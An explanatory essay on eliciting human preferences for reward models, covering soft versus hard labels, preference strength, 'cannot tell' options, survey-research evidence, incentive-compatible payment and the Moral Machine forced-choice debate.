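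An image classifier trained with soft labels from about six people per photograph performed about as well as one trained with hard labels from 51. But a soft label took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a hard label, so six soft labels took about 192 seconds per photograph and 51 hard labels took about 92. Soft labels therefore required fewer annotators but about twice as much total time, which could still be worthwhile where suitable annotators are scarce. With only one annotator per photograph, soft labels gave clearly better results than hard ones.

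The probabilities themselves may have contributed little. Collins and colleagues also trained a classifier on labels that ignored the probabilities and gave equal weight to each person's two most likely options. Its prediction error was slightly higher (1.30 versus 1.28 on one test and 2.45 versus 2.36 on another), but the margins of error overlapped. They conclude that the probabilities help, but a designer might get most of the benefit by asking for a first and second choice. They estimate this would take six people about 77 seconds per photograph.

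Soft labels can reveal doubt even when annotators agree. If every annotator is 51% sure that a photograph shows a truck, the hard labels will be unanimous although everyone is nearly undecided. Where objectives disagree, the numbers are harder to interpret. "60% for patient A" could mean that A has a slightly better claim, that the annotator is 60% sure A has the better claim, or that the annotator would choose A six times out of ten. Collins and colleagues warn that even "50%" may mean different things to different annotators.

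### Does knowing the strength improve a reward model?

In theory, a learner can use the strength of preferences to infer the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a reward model. The method ranks comparisons by some sign of strength and trains the model to separate the rewards of the two replies more widely when the preference is stronger. It needs only the order of the strengths, and it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, so annotators need not mean the same thing by "clear".

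Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of language-model replies. Using agreement among the annotators raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the annotators' own marks of "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response time did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the marks are noisy and that the method could not make full use of them, because it needs comparisons with different marks and one mark was much more common than the other.

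When people hold different values, their level of agreement is a misleading sign of how strongly they prefer an answer. The people who chose opposite patients in the kidney study may each have had a strong preference, but a learner that used agreement to measure strength would treat the two patients' claims as nearly equal. Disagreement is also common in ordinary training data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators had conflicting preferences for about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another collection of judgments on language-model replies.

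### Response time and re-reading

Response time is one sign of uncertainty that requires no extra question. According to a common psychological model, people gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead, so they should answer quickly when the options differ greatly in value. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this idea to learn rewards from both choices and response times. Its method is designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards.

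Koriat's students were more confident when they answered quickly, with an average confidence of 90 for the faster half of their answers and 74 for the slower half. In the kidney studies, slower answers also tended to be less stable. Regier and colleagues found longer response times among the more careful respondents, which is compatible with Koriat's result because they compared different people, whereas Koriat compared each student's fast and slow answers. An unusually slow answer from one person may indicate doubt, but a person who is always slow may just be careful.

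In MultiPref, though, annotation times were not useful even when compared within each annotator. One likely reason is that annotators also had to spend time rating strength, judging several categories and justifying their choice.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read two language-model replies before choosing between them. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. They returned to a section they had already read in 54% of cases, most often the reply they went on to choose.

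Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed switched more often between the two replies and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The switching fits an earlier finding in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* that people are less confident when their gaze switches more often between options.

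These differences are too small to show whether a particular answer is reliable. Annotators who disagreed moved between sections an average of 2.56 times while reading, compared with 2.42 for those who agreed, but individuals typically varied by about one move. De Langis and colleagues also measured agreement between people, so some of the "disagreement" may reflect different values. They suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, but this fits poorly with their finding that re-reading was associated with agreement. Going back and forth between the replies would be a better reason to ask a follow-up question.

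### Dropping weak answers or giving them less weight

Developers often remove answers that look unreliable. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 strong preferences out of 821 usable judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, averages only the three strength ratings closest to one another. If three annotators considered A slightly better and two considered B much better, this rule would discard both ratings for B, although an average of all five would lean towards B.

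We can use the accuracies implied by the retest to see what is lost by dropping weak answers. Suppose those accuracies are right and the proportions stay the same, with 46 strong answers for every 29 weak ones.

| Treatment of weak answers | Average information per answer collected |
|---|---|
| Give them less weight | 0.28 bits |
| Treat them like strong answers | 0.26 bits |
| Drop them | 0.23 bits |

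On these figures, a learner would do better to ignore the strength ratings than to use them to discard answers. The best weight for a weak answer is about half that of a strong one, because two weak answers that agree move the learner as far as one strong answer does, from 0.5 to about 0.85.

Dropping weak answers can give the opposite result from weighting all answers by their accuracy. For example, two people might say that patient A's claim is much better, while five say that patient B's is slightly better. If the five weak answers are dropped, "longest wait first", which favours A, has a probability of 0.97. If all seven answers are weighted by their accuracy, "most years gained first", which favours B, has a probability of about 0.73.

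Weak answers are also likely to be most common where learned objectives disagree. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) asked annotators which of two pieces of music followed the instructions better, which had better musical quality, and how confident they were in each answer. In 718 of 4,027 votes, the two criteria favoured different pieces. Average confidence in these votes was 3.2 for instructions and 3.3 for quality, compared with 3.7 for both when the same piece won on both criteria. Dropping low-confidence answers would therefore remove a disproportionate share of the conflicts.

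Some of those conflicts may have been accidental. If two pieces are almost equally good, annotators will be unsure about both questions, and their answers will sometimes conflict by chance. But a learner would still lose evidence about real trade-offs along with the accidental conflicts.

Correcting for uncertainty has had mixed results in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. Regier and colleagues describe one study in which changing uncertain answers brought the estimates close to what people actually paid. In another, changing uncertain answers made the estimates worse, and giving those answers less weight made no difference.

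Dropping an answer is right if the person was guessing, but a rating of "slightly better" does not show that they were. With enough repeats of the question, a designer can estimate how much weight the answer should get instead of assuming it. Weighting answers by reliability will not settle a disagreement in which two people care a great deal about one outcome and five care a little about the other, because all seven answers may be accurate. The designer then has to decide how much strength of preference should count.

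## Should people be allowed to say they cannot tell?

Where learned objectives disagree, designers should usually let people say that they can't tell, but should keep this reply separate from similar ones, such as "the two are equal". The option removes guesses, along with some weak but real preferences. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the people who use it would have been right if forced to choose.

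### Reasons for not choosing

Someone may pick neither patient in the kidney pair for any of several reasons, and a learner should infer something different from each.

| Reply | What the learner should infer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Little about the objective | Supply missing facts, or ask about a different pair |
| "The two are equal" | Objectives that score the patients alike are more probable | Treat it as an answer |
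| "They can't be compared" | The person may not put waiting time and years gained on one scale | Improve one option slightly and ask again |
| "I don't understand the question" | Nothing about the objective | Reword the question or add an example |
| "Both are bad" | Neither option is good enough, and their order is unknown | Record that both failed, and look for other options |

It is easy to confuse judging two options equal with being unable to compare them. Suppose a person declines to choose between patient A, who has waited longer, and patient B, who would gain twenty years. If the person considers the two claims exactly equal, raising B's gain to twenty-one years should lead them to choose B. If they cannot weigh waiting time against years of life, they will probably still decline. This test is imperfect because people often say "equal" when they mean "roughly equal", so the improvement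 has to be large enough to matter to them.

A single button can also combine "both are bad" with "I don't know", so that an annotator who is sure both of a language model's replies are terrible leaves the same record as one who has no idea. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a language model should use what it remembers about a user, avoids this by having annotators select every acceptable reply, or none, and mark uncertainty separately.

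Better instructions can prevent some misunderstandings. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to judge clips of simulated driving. Accuracy improved when the workers saw five examples with an expert's analysis as well as the task description. It improved again, to 98% agreement with the experts, when the researchers discarded labels from workers who did badly on a set of expert-labelled clips. The experts had an answer for these clips, so the result doesn't show that examples would help people judge a contested case, where an expert's analysis might just teach them the expert's view.

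### "Equal" as evidence

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to three objectives for the kidney pair: "longest wait first", "most years gained first" and a balanced objective that gives the two patients the same score. The invented figures below show how likely a person with each objective in mind is to give each reply.

| Intended objective | "A" | "B" | "Equal" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
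| Longest wait first | 75% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Most years gained first | 10% | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| Balance the two | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% |

If the person says "equal", Bayes' rule gives weights in the ratio 5 to 5 to 40. The balanced objective rises from a probability of 0.33 to 0.80, and the other two fall to 0.10 each. The answer "A" would produce a smaller shift, raising "longest wait first" to 0.68. If the person says "don't know", every objective keeps its probability of 0.33, because that reply is equally likely under all three and shows only that this question didn't work for this person.

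If the screen has a single "can't choose" button for both replies, the chance of a click is 50% under the balanced objective and 15% under each of the other two. A click therefore raises the probability of the balanced objective to about 0.63, which is too low if the person meant "equal" and far too high if they meant "don't know".

A reply of "don't know" can be evidence about which objective a person holds. People who balance two considerations may find the pair harder to judge than people who care about only one. If the first group said "don't know" 20% of the time and the second 10%, the reply would raise the probability of the balanced objective to 0.50. Unless a designer has data to justify such figures, it is safer to leave the probabilities unchanged and ask a different question.

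An answer of "equal" can also reveal that the learner's list of possible objectives is incomplete. If the only candidates were "longest wait first" and "most years gained first", that answer would have only a 5% chance under either one, so it would not favour one over the other. Several such answers in a row would suggest that people have an objective the learner hasn't considered.

### How training data records a non-choice

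Reward models usually learn from a pair of numbers for each comparison: (1, 0) if the person preferred the first option and (0, 1) if they preferred the second. A common label for "equal" is (0.5, 0.5). Yuan and colleagues use it this way and list no label for "can't tell", so an annotator who can't tell has to claim a preference or a tie. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for teaching robots from comparisons, uses (0.5, 0.5) for "incomparable".

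The label affects what the model learns. If P is the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first option, the training penalty for a (0.5, 0.5) label is

penalty = −½ log P − ½ log (1 − P)

This penalty is smallest when P is 0.5, meaning the two options have equal value in the Bradley-Terry model. It is also the average penalty for an answer decided by a coin toss, since each label would come up half the time. Recording "don't know" as (0.5, 0.5) therefore pulls the model in the same direction, on average, as forcing the person to guess, but without the randomness.

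Labelling "don't know" replies (0.5, 0.5) matters little to most designers when ten in every hundred people give them, but more when forty do. Suppose 85% of the other sixty prefer B. The label lowers the average preference for B to 71%, and a reward model that fits this average will put B ahead by 0.90. Leaving out the "don't know" replies would put B ahead by 1.73, almost twice as much. If the forty had meant "equal", though, the smaller difference would be a fair summary of everyone's answers.

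### The dispute in survey research

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Supporters say that without it, people who have no opinion will invent one and distort the results. Opponents say that it lets people satisfice, choosing "don't know" to avoid the effort of forming an opinion and fitting it to the listed answers. According to satisficing theory, people do this more when the question is difficult or when they find such questions hard.

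Krosnick and colleagues (2002) compared the two accounts using nine experiments in three household surveys. Leaving the option out did not lower the quality of the answers, which they judged partly by how consistent people were over time. If the option mainly removed guesses, offering it should have improved the remaining answers. The option also attracted people who put little effort into the survey. Many survey organisations now follow their recommendation not to offer it.

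Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the question again because the earlier surveys dated from around 1990 and used interviewers, while most surveys are now online. One participant answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax and was later asked the same question without that option. The participant wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

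Researchers randomly assigned 4,810 members of a US online panel to two groups. Both groups said whether they supported or opposed eight policies, but only one group saw a "don't know" option. The researchers told everyone in advance that they could leave questions blank, but this had little effect on the group without the visible option, who did so only 10 times out of 19,240. The group with the option gave no opinion 2,868 times, or 15%.

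The next table gives the results by issue. A positive shift means that the option moved the result further from an even split among people who gave an opinion, which should happen if the option removes random guesses. The least informed people are the 18% who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics.

| Issue | Chose "don't know" | Shift, everyone | Shift, least informed |
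|---|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 38.5% | Slightly negative | 10 points |
| Capital gains tax cut | 20% | Slightly negative | Not positive |
| Covid vaccine mandates | About 6–13% | 3 points | Not positive |
| Abortion (*Roe v. Wade*) | About 6–13% | 1.5–1.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Infrastructure bill | About 6–13% | 1.5–1.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Minimum wage | About 6–13% | 1.5–1.9 points | 3.0 points |
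| Transgender military service | About 6–13% | Under 1 point | 5.0 points |
| Border security | About 6–13% | Under 1 point | Not positive |

In the whole sample, only the 3-point shift on vaccines was statistically significant. The average shift over all eight issues was 1 point, which could be due to chance. Among the least informed, the shifts on the estate tax, abortion and infrastructure were significant. None would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight issues, but three significant results out of eight would be unlikely if the option had no effect. The best-informed people's opinions hardly moved on the five issues where the least informed moved as predicted.

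Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that the option matters mainly on issues that get little public attention. Their conclusion fits the data on who used the option better than the data on how opinion shifted. Abortion gets a lot of attention, and 98% of those who answered were fairly or extremely sure of their view, yet it had the second-largest shift in opinion among the least informed.

Offering a "don't know" option can also change how groups appear to differ. On infrastructure and abortion, it changed which group seemed more supportive, the least informed or the best informed. A designer who compares groups of annotators could mistake one group's guesses for a difference in values.

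### Were the missing answers guesses?

People who answered when they could opt out were more confident than people who had to answer. The difference averaged 0.2 standard deviations and ranged from 0.07 on the minimum wage to 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien regard this as evidence against satisficing, because they see no reason why people who opt out to save effort should be less sure than anyone else. One plausible reason is that a weak opinion takes more effort to work out than a strong one, so people with weak opinions may be the ones who opt out to save effort.

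The figures for the estate tax allow a rough check. On a scale from 1 ("not sure at all") to 4 ("extremely sure"), average confidence was 3.0 without the option and 3.39 with it. If the option changed only who answered, the 38.5% who opted out would have averaged about 2.4 if they had been forced to choose, because

0.615 × 3.39 + 0.385 × 2.4 ≈ 3.0

That is between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". The people who opted out were less sure than the rest, but many of them probably leaned toward one answer.

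The small shifts in opinion don't rule out widespread guessing either. If 15% of people guess at random and the rest split 70 to 30, forcing everyone to answer changes the result from 70% to 67%. Pollsters who want to know which side is ahead can ignore such a change, but a learner that treats each answer as evidence can't, because it would give guesses as much weight as considered answers.

### When the option helps a learner

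Both sides of the survey dispute can be right, because the value of a "can't tell" option depends on who uses it. Suppose six people in ten have a clear view and pick the patient favoured by the intended objective 85% of the time. The other four would say "can't tell" if they could. The table gives the average information per person asked, for a learner choosing between two equally likely objectives.

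| If forced, the other four are right | Forced choice | "Can't tell" ends the question | "Can't tell", then "Which way do you lean?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.13 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 60% of the time | 0.19 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 70% of the time | 0.26 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.28 bits |

If those four people would only be guessing, as the case for a "cannot tell" option assumes, forcing them to choose loses almost half of the information. If they would be right 70% of the time, as Krosnick and colleagues' findings suggest they might be, letting them opt out loses a little information. The two policies preserve the same amount of information if they would be right about 67% of the time.

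Asking for a leaning does at least as well as either policy in every row, because the learner receives the weak answers marked as weak. The calculation assumes that the learner is given each group's accuracy and that the follow-up question doesn't change who says "can't tell". It also ignores the time the extra question takes.

Points of divergence are often unusual cases that people have never thought about, so, as with the estate tax, fewer people will have an opinion ready than on abortion or the minimum wage. But many people couldn't answer the tax question because they didn't know how the tax works. In the kidney pair, the facts are on the screen, and the difficulty is deciding how much each one should count. Explaining the facts better would therefore help people answer the tax question, but it might not help much with the kidney pair.

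The kidney experiments can't show how many people needed a "cannot tell" option, because their participants had to choose. Their average stability of about 86% could reflect fairly steady views throughout the group, or a mix of people who never waver and people who guess. Letting people opt out would lose information in the first case but mostly remove guesses in the second. A designer can find out which is true by offering the option on half the repeats and checking whether the people who use it gave steady answers on the other half.

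People may also use "don't know" to avoid stating a view they expect others to dislike. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Berinsky (2004), who found that the option biased results on racial integration in this way. If one objective is more embarrassing to support than another, the learner will get too few answers from its supporters. This matters less where neither answer is shameful, as with the kidney pair.

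### Predicting "I don't know"

A learner that can predict when people will say they cannot tell can avoid wasting questions. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried this with a simulated car that learned how its user would like it to drive. The car showed two drives and asked which was better. It then made a feature query, asking which of seven features was most responsible for the preference. The features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane.

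In their model, the chance that a person names a feature grows with the importance of the feature to that person and with the difference between the two drives on it:

P(feature) ∝ e^(β × importance × difference)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks out the feature that matters most. If one feature dominates, the person will probably name it. If all the features matter about equally, the probabilities will be close to 1/d, where d is the number of features. The rule for predicting "I don't know" follows directly:

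- if every feature's probability is within ε of 1/d, the person says "I don't know"
- otherwise, the person names a feature

Basu and colleagues set ε at 0.066 based on a pilot study. With seven features, 1/d is about 0.143, so the rule predicts "I don't know" only when every probability is between about 0.077 and 0.209.

When a user answers the feature question with "I don't know," the car ignores that answer but still learns from the comparison. Allowing this answer helped in a simulation repeated 100 times with one set of true preferences. After 40 queries, the car assigned a probability of 0.8 to objectives close to the true one if users could say "I don't know" and 0.6 if they had to name a feature.

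Basu and colleagues then let the car use the rule to choose its questions. They expected a further gain, but the same probability fell to 0.23, about as low as if the car had asked no feature questions. They suspect that the rule interacts badly with volume removal, the method the car used to choose questions. That is plausible because Bıyık and colleagues later proved that volume removal gives its best score to a query with two identical options. Nobody has shown that the rule works better with information gain.

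The rule also implies that "I don't know" is evidence about the user's objective. A user who cares only about speed can nearly always name a feature when speeds differ, while a user who balances everything often cannot. An "I don't know" should therefore make balanced objectives more probable, as in the kidney example with unequal rates, but the car discards the reply. Learning from it would be risky under an all-or-nothing rule, because a single unexpected "I don't know" would eliminate every objective under which the rule predicted a named feature.

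The feature query itself was a clearer success. Ten people, who could skip questions, each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query. When they later compared the driving styles the car had learned, they preferred the one from the feature queries 74% of the time. In the pilot study, people also made better comparisons when asked for a reason. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.3, the fitted models imply that people would choose the better one 84% of the time with the feature query and 62% without it. Some of this gain probably came from the car selecting pairs of drives that differed on only a few features.

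### Simulated people who skip

Most research on learning from comparisons uses simulated people, who until 2021 usually answered every question perfectly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated teachers with human failings, including two teachers that don't always choose. Each teacher receives two short clips of a robot and the true reward of each clip.

- The skipping teacher discards the question if even the better clip earns less than a cutoff.
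- The "equal" teacher answers (0.5, 0.5) if the two clips' rewards differ by less than a cutoff.

Both cutoffs are a tenth of the robot's current average score for a clip of that length. If the average is 20 points, the cutoffs are 2 points, so the skipping teacher discards a pair worth 1.5 and 0.2, and the "equal" teacher calls a pair worth 14 and 15 equal. The cutoffs rise as the robot improves, so a clip that was good enough early in training may not be later.

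On the hardest walking task, the robot learned more from either of the teachers that could decline to choose than from one that always picked the better clip. Teachers that gave wrong answers, for example by reversing one choice in ten, often made learning much worse. This supports letting people decline to choose when they would otherwise make errors.

An "equal" answer also did not mean that the question was badly chosen. On the same task, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of selecting pairs. Pairs about which the reward model was uncertain drew more "equal" answers than pairs selected by the other methods, yet the robot learned better from them. They attribute this to the pairs being more informative. If a reward model is uncertain which of two clips is better, an "equal" answer corrects it in the same way as any other answer.

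Allowing skips can hurt learning. In *CLARIFY*, a standard learning method did worse when its simulated teacher skipped unclear pairs, and a more elaborate reward model did not fix this. The method kept selecting pairs that the teacher couldn't judge, so it received fewer useful answers. *CLARIFY* did better by learning which pairs were likely to be clear. This differs from the *B-Pref* result partly because the teacher in *B-Pref* skips pairs in which both clips are poor, rather than pairs that are hard to tell apart.

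Neither simulation includes a person who doesn't know what they want. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* always know the true reward and decline to choose only because of what the clips contain. The skipping rule in *B-Pref* also treats "both are bad" as "can't be compared" and discards the answer, although a reward model could learn from it that both clips deserve a low score.

### How often people use the option

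How often people use the option depends on the cases. In *PairPref*, at least one of the two annotators marked uncertainty in only 5 of 400 situations (1.25%). They agreed on almost everything else about those situations, so few of the cases were difficult. In the survey of US policies, the rate ranged from about 6% to 38.5%.

Comparing how often people choose "cannot tell" in different cases is more useful than looking at the overall rate, which doesn't show whether people have clear views or are lazy. If people rarely use the option on ordinary cases but use it often where two objectives disagree, the conflict between the objectives probably makes the question hard. If one annotator uses it everywhere, that person's habits are a more likely explanation.

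### Paying people to skip honestly

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount for each question they answer, so guessing pays better than skipping. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that removes this incentive. The designer picks a threshold T, the confidence below which people should skip, and hides some check questions with known answers among the rest. Each worker starts with a small sum, which changes with every check question:

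- a correct answer multiplies it by 1/T
- a skip leaves it unchanged
- a wrong answer reduces it to zero

If a worker believes an answer has probability p of being right, giving it multiplies the sum by p/T on average, where T is the threshold. This is more than 1 only if p is greater than T, so the worker can expect to earn most by answering when confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a worker who is 90% sure can expect to gain 12.5% by answering, and one who is 70% sure can expect to lose 12.5%. On a question with two options, T must be above 0.5 to have any effect, because the more likely option always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

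If the top payment is $1 and there are ten check questions, the starting sum is 0.8¹⁰ dollars, or about 11 cents. A worker who skips everything keeps the 11 cents. A worker who answers every question at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the dollar and otherwise gets nothing.

Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the check questions are all wrong. They tested their payment schemes on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with more than 900 worker-task pairs. Error rates fell significantly, often to half or less, at the same or lower cost.

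The proof assumes that workers maximise their average earnings. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) replaces this assumption with prospect theory, a psychological account in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and weigh probabilities inaccurately. A worker who hates losing the money earned so far might skip a question even when 90% sure of the answer. The designer would then have to lower the threshold to recover the good answers lost this way.

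A more serious obstacle is that the rule works only for questions with right answers, and contested cases have none. A designer could hide easy cases among the contested ones and pay only for the easy ones, but workers would soon notice that the hard moral questions never affect their pay. Treating the majority's answer as the right one would be worse. In the kidney study, where 47% of choices went to patient B, a worker who sincerely favoured B would learn to skip the question or vote for A.

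For contested cases, the simplest arrangement is to pay the same for "can't tell" as for a choice. This removes the reward for guessing, but people may still opt out to save effort. A follow-up question about which way they lean helps here too, because it makes opting out no quicker than answering. The designer can also include a few pairs in which one patient has waited longer and would gain more years, but the two are otherwise the same. Someone who often says "can't tell" about those pairs is probably not finding the choice difficult.

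## What if the options leave out the answer people want?

People who don't find the answer they want among the options usually pick the least bad one. Their answers can then be consistent and nearly unanimous, even though hardly anyone would pick that option if they could answer freely. A dispute about self-driving cars shows how large this error can be, and how hard it is to add the missing option without steering people towards it.

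### Forty million forced choices

The Moral Machine is a website that opened in 2016 to find out whom people want a self-driving car to spare when it cannot save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each case, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of characters and spared another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, but they could not answer that the car should ignore who the characters were.

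The groups differed in several ways at once, such as their size, the characters' age, gender and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. For each feature, Awad and colleagues estimated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over the other features. The gap was 49 percentage points for the young over the old, 35 for high over low social status, and 12 for women over men. A 12-point gap means that women were spared in about 56% of the cases that set women against men.

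A German ethics commission said in 2017 that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gave children no special status should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children, but they did not tell policymakers to follow public opinion.

### Adding "treat equally"

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argued that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from how the website posed the question. In the paper's first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered eight questions, each about a single feature. About half had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

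The table's last two columns show how many people chose the equal option. The final column comes from a second study with different wording. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the figures for age and number.

| Feature | Forced choice | "Treat equally" | Reworded option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
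| Number of people | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The forced answers favoured the same groups as the Moral Machine, but by much larger margins. Women won 87.7% of the forced votes, compared with about 56% of the cases in the Moral Machine. This is probably because the two forced options differed only in gender, so even a slight preference could decide the answer, whereas on the Moral Machine website people also weighed age, number and other factors. A near-unanimous forced choice can therefore result from a weak preference.

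In the first study, the equal option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought that nobody would die. In the second study, 843 Americans saw a version of this option in which the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether someone was a man or a woman. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

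In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One made decisions using only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. But this was itself a forced choice, and it bundled several policies together. Someone who wanted the car to spare children but not to favour the rich had to accept both policies or reject both. In the second study, 38.8% had wanted to spare the young, yet only about 10% in the third study chose the car that considered age, so bundling age with other personal features probably put some people off.

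### The reply from the Moral Machine's designers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, conceded that visitors had no way to ask for equality explicitly, but argued that they could still express it in their choices. Every case varied at least two features, so someone who thought age should not count could decide based on the other features. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have vanished from the results.

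They also objected to the wording of the new option. The first two options described a trade-off, while "treat equally" sounded purely positive. They suggested it would be equally accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They placed the second study's wording between these two, and pointed out that it had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Bigman and Gray understated this change when they called the result on law-breaking the only substantial departure from their first study. Still, wording may not explain the whole change, because the second study used a younger convenience sample from the United States alone.

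Their reply also included unpublished data from the website. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant age should make no difference. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, 585,531 people in all.

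Visitors' final slider settings still clearly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving against staying on course, the most common setting was equal treatment, but these preferences had been weak in the forced choices too. The two formats differed clearly only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the forced choices but then set the slider to equal treatment.

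The sliders probably understate support for equality. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions, and the sliders started at those decisions, so visitors could easily leave them there. The reversal on social status is more convincing because it happened despite this. But the middle of each slider had no label in words, so some people who chose it may have been undecided.

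The two sides disagree less than it seems from their headline figures. A 49-point gap for age could mean everyone favoured the young about three-quarters of the time, but it would also appear if about half the visitors always saved the young and the rest ignored age. In the second case, the gap for a feature should be no larger than the share of people who want the car to consider it. The next table compares the gaps with those shares, which come from Bigman and Gray's second study.

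| Feature | Gap in the Moral Machine | People who wanted the car to consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 12 points | 7.4% |
| Fitness | 16 points | 11.2% |
| Social status | 35 points | 15.3% |
| Age | 49 points | 38.9% |

The gaps for gender and fitness are only about 5 points too large, and differences between the samples could easily explain that. The gap for social status is 20 points too large. Apparently, many visitors let status influence their choices although they would not want a car to do the same, and the slider results support this.

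### What does "equally" mean?

Bigman later co-wrote a critique of his own third option. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "equal" treatment can mean several things. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve, killing a man instead. If it chooses at random, both run the same risk. If it never swerves, the woman dies because she happens to be in the way, so the risks are unequal, but her gender plays no part in the decision.

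They propose "impartiality" as the better concept, meaning that certain facts about the victims must not influence the choice. Impartiality rules out some reasons for a decision but doesn't determine what the car should do, so it also needs a decision rule. Staying on course, choosing at random and alternating between the two victims are all impartial, and each would kill different people.

In a test of three impartial rules, 102 people considered nine dilemmas about gender, social status or age. Each dilemma offered one impartial rule and two options that favored one group or the other. People chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Some people may have chosen to stay on course because they think it is worse to swerve into someone, whatever their view of impartiality.

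Answers depended more on the feature at stake than on the rule. Averaged over the three rules, 90% chose the impartial option for gender, 74% for status and only 41% for age. A majority has opposed considering gender under every wording so far. For age, support for equal treatment fell from 77% to 61% to 41% as the option changed from a general phrase to a specific rule. The samples differed, so the wording may not be the whole cause, but a designer could not safely treat any of the three figures as the public's view. Awad and colleagues had suggested that the two methods may draw out different parts of preferences that have not yet settled, which would make them constructed preferences.

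Some people want a lottery even when it could do more harm. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, had people in a laboratory decide whether one person or two others would lose the money they had just earned, or let a computer choose at random. Of 50 people who made the decision for real, 48% took the money from the one person and 46% left it to chance. A separate group of 72 rated how moral each decision was, and half gave the random choice the highest score, so people probably didn't choose it just to avoid deciding. The losses were only a few euros, but the result suggests that some people who ask for equal treatment may mean equal chances, even for groups of different sizes.

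### What a learner can infer from the options it offered

The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to more than two options:

P(option) = e^(value of that option) / sum of e^(value) over all the options offered

Suppose that saving women has a value of 2, saving men 0 and ignoring gender 6. If people must choose between the first two, the model predicts that 88% of answers will favour women. If all three are offered, it predicts that 98% will favour ignoring gender. These predictions are very close to Bigman and Gray's results, so the same values can produce both. But if ignoring gender had a value of −6, 88% of the forced answers would still favour women. The formula doesn't include the value of a missing option, so forced answers provide no information about it, however many people give them.

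This is a serious problem for a system whose candidate objectives are all wrong. Suppose a car's training data fit two objectives equally well, "spare women first" and "spare men first", and each predicts the answer it favours 88% of the time. After three answers in favour of women, the first objective has a probability above 0.99. Evidence against one wrong objective counts as support for the other, and more answers would not expose the mistake, because "spare women first" predicts that 88% of answers will favour women. Test-retest agreement could also be excellent.

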